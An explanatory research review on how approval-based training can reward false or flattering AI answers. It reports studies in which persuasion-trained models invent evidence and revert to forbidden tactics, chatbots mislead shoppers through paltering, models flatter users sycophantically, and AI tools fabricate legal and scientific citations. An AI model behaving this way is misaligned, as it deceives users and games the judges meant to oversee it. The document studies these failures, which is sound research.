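One of the methods closely resembles approval training. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. Choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The drop in accuracy was small, but the reward model had only about a dozen replies to choose from each time.

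Accuracy dropped more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which change in training was responsible.

The pattern might arise because false claims are especially convincing, or because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. After they controlled for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims had no additional link with persuasion. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

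The researchers estimated what would happen if a developer combined all the most persuasive methods. The AI would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average condition. Accurate claims would rise from about 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation, about three times as many, and inaccurate claims would rise from about 0.9 to 6.6, about seven times as many.

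Facts, or things that look like facts, seem to be what changes people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied many features of conversations in which an AI reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect became much weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

Listeners have trouble telling which facts are real. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared 13 groups of conversations with human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinions, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With only 13 groups, the gap between these figures is uncertain. Listeners' ratings of the speakers are more informative. The share of a speaker's claims that were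 inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up". Listeners were also about equally likely to feel they had learned a lot, whether or not the claims were accurate. A model seeking approval would therefore gain about as much from an invented statistic as from a real one.

### Checking an answer that the model chose

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to take, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, let GPT-4 choose its own answers, as an ordinary chatbot does. They gave each of 106 people 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right on most questions but not all. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of the two possible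 answers was, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their approval contained some information about the truth. But their final accuracy was 73–74%, no better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

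Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. How much this should reassure someone depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer before searching, and that a search never contradicts a right answer but contradicts a wrong one 80% of the time. Finding no contradiction should raise the judge's confidence to about 94%. If the search would contradict a wrong answer only 20% of the time, confidence should rise to only about 79%. A layperson's search on specialised questions about law or surgery may be closer to the second case.

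Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer, but the list did not help. Where GPT-4 had been wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer, so a judge who lets the model decide what to check loses much of the benefit of checking.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered factual questions better than either could alone. They may have done this by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In line with this, people who answered wrongly had exchanged more messages with the model (5.6 on average, compared with 4.5). Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations.

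Such a strategy gets good results from a good model, but it produces poor training data, because the judge then rewards truthful answers only when the judge already knows the answer.

### Rewarding a model for changing a juror's mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to retrain two small Qwen models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on their success at persuasion, which none of the experiments above did. The models played the prosecutor in real criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and nobody argued for the defence. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a prosecutor made something up. A larger Qwen model played a juror and said after each of three rounds how likely it was to convict.

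The prosecutor's only rewards were the rise in the juror's probability of convicting and a small bonus for using the right format. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved the stubborn juror to about 59% on average before training, and to 96% after 100 training steps. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

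The stubborn juror led to more dishonesty than the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor was inventing evidence in almost every case it argued before the stubborn juror and in 73% of cases before the neutral one. Both prosecutors also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics went with larger changes in belief. They had the original models argue in many different ways, labelled 42 tactics in 8,800 of the resulting conversations, and adjusted for how easy each case was to win. Misrepresenting the evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing facts were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were some legitimate tactics, including appeals to logic. Honest argument could therefore earn the prosecutor its reward, but the reward did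 not favour honest argument over deception.

### Invention by mistake and on purpose

An invented claim is not necessarily a deliberate lie. To test whether the prosecutors recognised their own claims as invented, the researchers showed them 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked whether each was true. They asked some of the questions outside the trial and others during it, while the model was still playing the prosecutor.

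The models often accepted invented claims as true even outside the trial, which suggests that some of the fabrications were mistakes. They accepted more of these claims when they were still in the role of prosecutor. They also accepted more after further training, even though the claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than the early ones.

All the claims in this test were false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would have produced the same pattern. Still, the result complicates the idea that a model always identifies the truth and then chooses whether to state it. Training on approval may also make the model worse at identifying which claims the evidence supports.

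Wei and colleagues added training in recognising fabrications. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many illegitimate tactics as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. A list of permitted and forbidden tactics, together with practice on examples of honest persuasion, improved the models' behaviour at first. But they returned to the forbidden tactics as training on the juror's verdicts continued, sometimes after their reasoning had identified them as forbidden. GPT-4o had become more accurate when Costello and colleagues told it to be truthful, but nobody was then training it with a reward that favoured ignoring the instruction.

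Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic that an auditing model found in a conversation. Moving the stubborn juror from 10% to 100% certainty earned 0.9, so using three kinds of forbidden tactic would cancel that reward. After 200 steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer of these tactics, but their effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter. Combining the penalty with the list of tactics and with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. It reduced forbidden tactics by 72% and 60% and allowed larger gains in persuasion.

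The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because it applied only once for each kind of tactic, so a prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty.

The same Qwen model played both the auditor and the juror. It could find invented claims when the researchers asked it to look for them, but as a juror it still moved towards conviction as the number of invented claims grew. A judge may therefore be able to detect a falsehood but fail to do so when forming an overall opinion. Developers may get more truthful models by rewarding the results of a specific check than by rewarding that opinion.

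### How far persuasion resembles approval

The sixfold rise in invented claims occurred when positions were assigned and could not be changed to fit the evidence. A model trained on approval can usually change its answer, and will tend to do so if the truth is easier to defend, so the result probably overstates what approval training would do to a model that was free to follow the evidence. But assigned positions are not the only cause of fabrication. The small Qwen model invented facts after training on a reward model that favoured confident detail, even though nobody told it what to argue.

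Whether a model with a free choice would pick the truth depends on what its judges already believe. Suppose Claude always corrected 41% of wrong answers and spoiled 22% of right ones, as it did on balance in the quiz. If a share s of people started with the right answer, Claude's approval rates would be

- for the right answer, s + 0.41(1 − s)
- for the wrong answer, (1 − s) + 0.22s.

The right answer would win more approval if s, the share of people who start out right, was above about 0.43. A similar estimate from Rahman and colleagues' consultancies put the threshold at 0.14, so it varies with the questions and the speaker. By both estimates, the truth can win even when most people start out wrong, but not when nearly everyone does.

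A chatbot can earn high ratings by telling people what they already believe, even though this hardly changes their beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI changed beliefs about equally in both directions but got better ratings for defending the theories that people had found partly credible. Persuasion experiments may therefore underestimate the reward for sycophancy.

The difficulty of telling real evidence from invented evidence applies more directly to chatbots, because it does not depend on who chose the conclusion. A chatbot that picks the right answer still has to support it, and its users will often approve of a made-up statistic as readily as a real one. Approval could therefore favour true conclusions on most questions but do little to keep the supporting evidence accurate.

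## Whether errors surface later and cost approval

A user who approves of a made-up statistic today may regret it next week, when a colleague asks where it came from. Optimists about approval training expect such discoveries to make up for the errors judges miss at first. How well these discoveries correct a model depends on how many errors people find and what they then do about them.

### From a mistake to a lower reward

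For a late discovery to make a model more truthful, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The error shows itself, for instance when a program crashes.
2. The user notices.
3. The user traces the problem to the chatbot's answer and does not put it down to bad luck.
4. The complaint reaches the developer's training data, or affects somebody's decision about which chatbot to pay for.

Suppose a false answer initially earns 0.2 units more approval than a true one, half of such errors surface later, and users trace and report a fifth of those. One false answer in ten then leads to a complaint, so the penalty for a complaint must exceed 2 units to outweigh the initial gain. If a complaint only cancels an approval worth 1 unit, the false answer still earns 0.1 units more than the true one on average.

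Correction depends on all four steps happening, so it can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable. If each happened 70% of the time, 24% of false answers would end in a complaint that counts, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.83. If each happened half the time, the share would be 6% and the penalty would have to exceed 3.2.

A large penalty works better against some errors than others. With a penalty of 10, the false answers in the example would lose more approval than they gain. But an error that surfaces only once in a hundred times, and that users report as rarely as before, would lose 0.02 on average, a tenth of what it gains. Training would remove the errors that people tend to discover and leave the rest. Cotra worries that late penalties might only teach a model to avoid detection. This can happen without any scheming, because hidden errors bring no penalty.

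People are less likely to report an error when they discover it late. They usually rate an answer soon after reading it, and someone who finds a mistake a month later has little reason to go back and change the rating. At work, the person who passed on the error may never hear about it. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), researchers found in March 2026 that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

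### Answers that people can judge only later, or never

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added "credence" qualities, which buyers cannot judge even afterwards. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

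A seller of bad tuna loses repeat customers. A surgeon who removes healthy appendixes may keep grateful patients for years. Chatbots give answers of both kinds:

| Answer | When an error is likely to show | What may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that does not run | Within seconds | Very little |
| A claim that a television has some feature | On delivery | The buyer never uses the feature |
| An invented case in a court filing | Within days or months | Nobody looks it up |
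| A program with a rare fault | After months or years | Other people have changed the program since |
| Investment advice | After years | Luck and the state of the market |
| Advice about a quarrel | Perhaps never | The user never sees how the other choice would have gone |

*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, models news outlets that want a reputation for being well informed. In the model, readers who cannot check a report tend to think better of an outlet that reports what they already expected. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards readers' beliefs, even though readers want only the truth. The more often readers later learn what really happened, the weaker the incentive to slant becomes.

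A simplified version shows how much later learning is needed. Suppose half of all chatbots are experts that are always right, and the other half are ordinary chatbots whose evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. A user thinks answer A is 60% likely to be right and answer B 40% likely, and assumes that every chatbot honestly reports what its evidence suggests. An ordinary chatbot has evidence for B, which raises the chance that B is right from 40% to 61%.

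If the user never learns the truth, saying A makes the user 53% confident that the chatbot is an expert, and saying B makes them 47% confident. If the user does learn the truth, a right answer raises that confidence to 59% and a wrong one reduces it to zero. The user's confidence then averages 36% if the chatbot says B and 23% if it says A. The chatbot therefore does better by saying B, as its evidence suggests, only if the user learns the truth at least 32% of the time. For a user who is only slightly surer of A, at 65%, the figure rises to 58%.

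### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to training when the judge learns the outcome before rating. In their main task, a shopper looking for a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, chooses among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

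A larger language model played the shopper and judged the conversations. When it judged them without knowing the outcome, training the chatbot raised the shopper's satisfaction, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated shopper first learned whether its purchase met its needs, satisfaction and real value rose together.

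The method uses a language model to simulate consequences, so nobody has to wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues explain that even an imperfect simulation can help, because the chatbot can inflate a shopper's immediate rating but not the simulator's prediction. The immediate rating depends on what the chatbot has led the shopper to expect, so the chatbot can raise it by raising expectations. The simulator does not use the chatbot's claims, so its prediction may be wrong, but those claims cannot make it more favorable.

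The researchers then tried both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service twice.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants rated the more truthful chatbot 0.05 points lower than the other, a tiny gap compared with the variation between participants. Afterwards, they rated it more than a point higher. Real people's first impressions would therefore have done little to reward either honesty or dishonesty. The less truthful chatbot had learned to mislead from simulated shoppers' first impressions, and the experiment does not show whether training on real shoppers' ratings would have made it as misleading.

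The experiment supports the reply that errors surface later and reduce approval, where buyers can judge a product in use. But the researchers guaranteed most of the steps this reply depends on by telling every buyer, moments after the purchase, whether the product was suitable and then asking for a new rating. People who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would have missed a good purchase and never found out. Feedback that comes only after a purchase therefore corrects false promises better than false discouragement.

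Chatbots that learn to be honest about products might also become more honest in answers nobody can judge. Liang and colleagues tested their chatbots on TrustLLM, a set of tests unrelated to shopping. The average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 for the original model, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Hindsight training also reduced sycophancy slightly. The improvement is modest, but it means developers may not need to observe the consequences of every kind of answer.

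*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely what the models had learned from immediate ratings. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for the truth. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also increased.

| What the feature table said | Original model claimed the feature | Trained model claimed the feature |
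|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's belief in each claim from the probabilities it gave to possible answers in a multiple-choice test. They define a "bullshit index" as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those probabilities and what the model asserts. The index is near 0 when the assertions follow the model's beliefs or consistently reverse them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 with training. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors had become worse at recognising their own inventions, but these shopping assistants mostly kept their knowledge of the products and stopped reporting it.

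After training, "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, did more damage than outright false claims. It lowered the value of the shopper's choice by 0.89 on average, up from 0.49. Unverified claims lowered it by 0.53, about as much as before. A shopper who was falsely told that a television had 8K resolution can report the false claim once the television arrives. A shopper who heard only about its good features may be just as disappointed but has no false claim to report. Late discovery may therefore reduce approval more reliably after a lie than after selective truth.

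### Advice whose alternative nobody sees

Personal advice is close to a credence good, which is one whose quality people can't judge even after using it. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise may lose a friend but will never know whether an apology would have helped, and can easily blame the friend.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

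Three experiments with 2,405 participants then compared sycophantic and critical answers. In two, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply. In the third, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model either to justify the person's behaviour or to condemn it.

After this conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They trusted the chatbot's competence 8% more and its morality 9% more. Many described a sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "honest".

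These differences are modest, and they partly reflect the comparison. The other chatbot called people's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which few people would like to hear. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Right after the conversation, participants also reported their intention to return, before anything had time to go wrong. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggested that people might change their preferences once they could see the sycophancy, as they would on learning that a friend's praise was insincere.

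A sycophantic AI kept an advantage over a neutral one through three weeks of use in an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants discussed relationships and everyday habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People normally prefer to ask close friends and family for advice rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment. It was linked to feeling understood and not to feeling more certain. Three weeks is long enough for the novelty of flattery to wear off, though bad advice may take longer to do visible harm.

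In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given different instructions. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

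About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of these versions or asked it for feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly better than the ordinary model. A developer guided by these ratings would therefore have had reason not to make the model more candid, but little reason to make it more sycophantic than it already was. Neither task gave participants much chance to discover a factual error, so the ratings could not reflect the large differences in accuracy.

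### Whether discovered errors cost trust

People lose trust in a machine when they catch it making mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, people likewise followed Claude less often after catching it defending a wrong answer.

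Lost trust affects how a user judges every later answer, true or false. The user may switch to another chatbot, but the developer cannot tell from this which answer was wrong. Switching also rewards truthfulness only if users can tell which product is more truthful.

Suppose someone asks each of two chatbots 1,000 questions in a year. One gets 50 wrong and the other 30. If the user has a one-in-ten chance of discovering each error, independently of the others, they will see an average of five errors from the worse chatbot and three from the better one. But about three times in ten, they will see at least as many errors from the better chatbot as from the worse one. A company that pools the experience of thousands of employees could easily tell which chatbot is more accurate, provided the employees report the errors they find. Large customers that keep records are therefore more likely to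 reward truthful answers than individuals who choose by impression are.

### How OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly complaints can work when a problem is obvious. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user trial and the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

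OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

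This is good evidence that approval in a short trial can be misleading and that wider use can correct it. But the flattery was obvious from the model's answers, so OpenAI did not have to wait for bad advice to have bad consequences. Users could also compare the model with the version they had used a few days earlier. If the flattery had increased gradually over a year, they would not have had that contrast.

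The withdrawal also removed only the sycophancy that the update had added. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested included a GPT-4o version from November 2024, well before the update, and they already commonly sided with users who were in the wrong. In 2026, Naveed and Fain still found substantial sycophancy in the ordinary behaviour of a newer OpenAI model, where no comparable public alarm had forced its removal.

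However, a complaint can lead to more than a penalty for one answer. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block releases over such behaviour even if users in a trial liked the model. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A test built for an error that users found can also catch similar errors that they would have missed. The four-step calculation leaves out this benefit, which may be the strongest point in favour of the reply.

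### Invented citations in court

An invented court case should be one of the hardest errors to get away with. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up, the judge can too, and the penalty can be public and humiliating. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By May 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 116 such incidents, 20 of them from that month, although the programmer Simon Willison had expected the 2023 story to deter other lawyers (Willison, 2025).

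*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 2026. Part of the growth reflects better searching, since Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025. Quarterly numbers have recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, although more cases from recent months may still be found. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

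The fall fits the claim that errors eventually reduce approval, but it came about three years after the first scandal. It is also unclear how much lawyers' complaints led developers to reduce invented citations, since the models may have improved for other reasons, such as better search tools.

The court punishes the person who filed the document, not the model that wrote it. Hicks reports that most of the people in the database were representing themselves, so many of them will never file another case and apply the lesson. Even repeated warnings can fail. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who was caught citing invented cases, promised to stop, and then did it again.

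A correction can also remove the evidence of an error without fixing the error. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its citations and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. The defendants noticed and wrote to the court again. If they had been less persistent, the corrected brief would have been harder to fault than the original, even though it was no more truthful.

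An opponent also won't point out every error. Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. The opposing lawyer benefits from these and has no reason to mention them. A client who loses because of a weak argument may conclude that the case was always hopeless.

### Errors that nobody reports

Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody found and a court wrote about, so a rise or fall in its count doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed. Estimating that number requires checking a large body of work, whether or not anybody has complained about it.

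In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million scientific references from 2.5 million papers to find out how many were invented. Some titles were already untraceable before ChatGPT because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase above that level. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone.

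Most of these references passed the checks that should have caught them. Moderators at the preprint site arXiv rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but about 79% of such references still got through. Among 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references that were later published in journals, about 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

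A made-up reference in a scientific paper is as easy to expose as a made-up case in a court filing, but a paper usually has no opponent who gains by checking. The trend in medicine also looked worse than the recent trend in the courts. According to Fortune (2026), one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to The Decoder, these references often appear in review articles that shape clinical guidelines. If a patient does badly after a doctor follows such a guideline, the doctor is very unlikely to trace the result to a reference that a chatbot invented.

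Even the audit by Zhao and colleagues detects only titles that do not exist, so it would not catch a chatbot that cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not contain.
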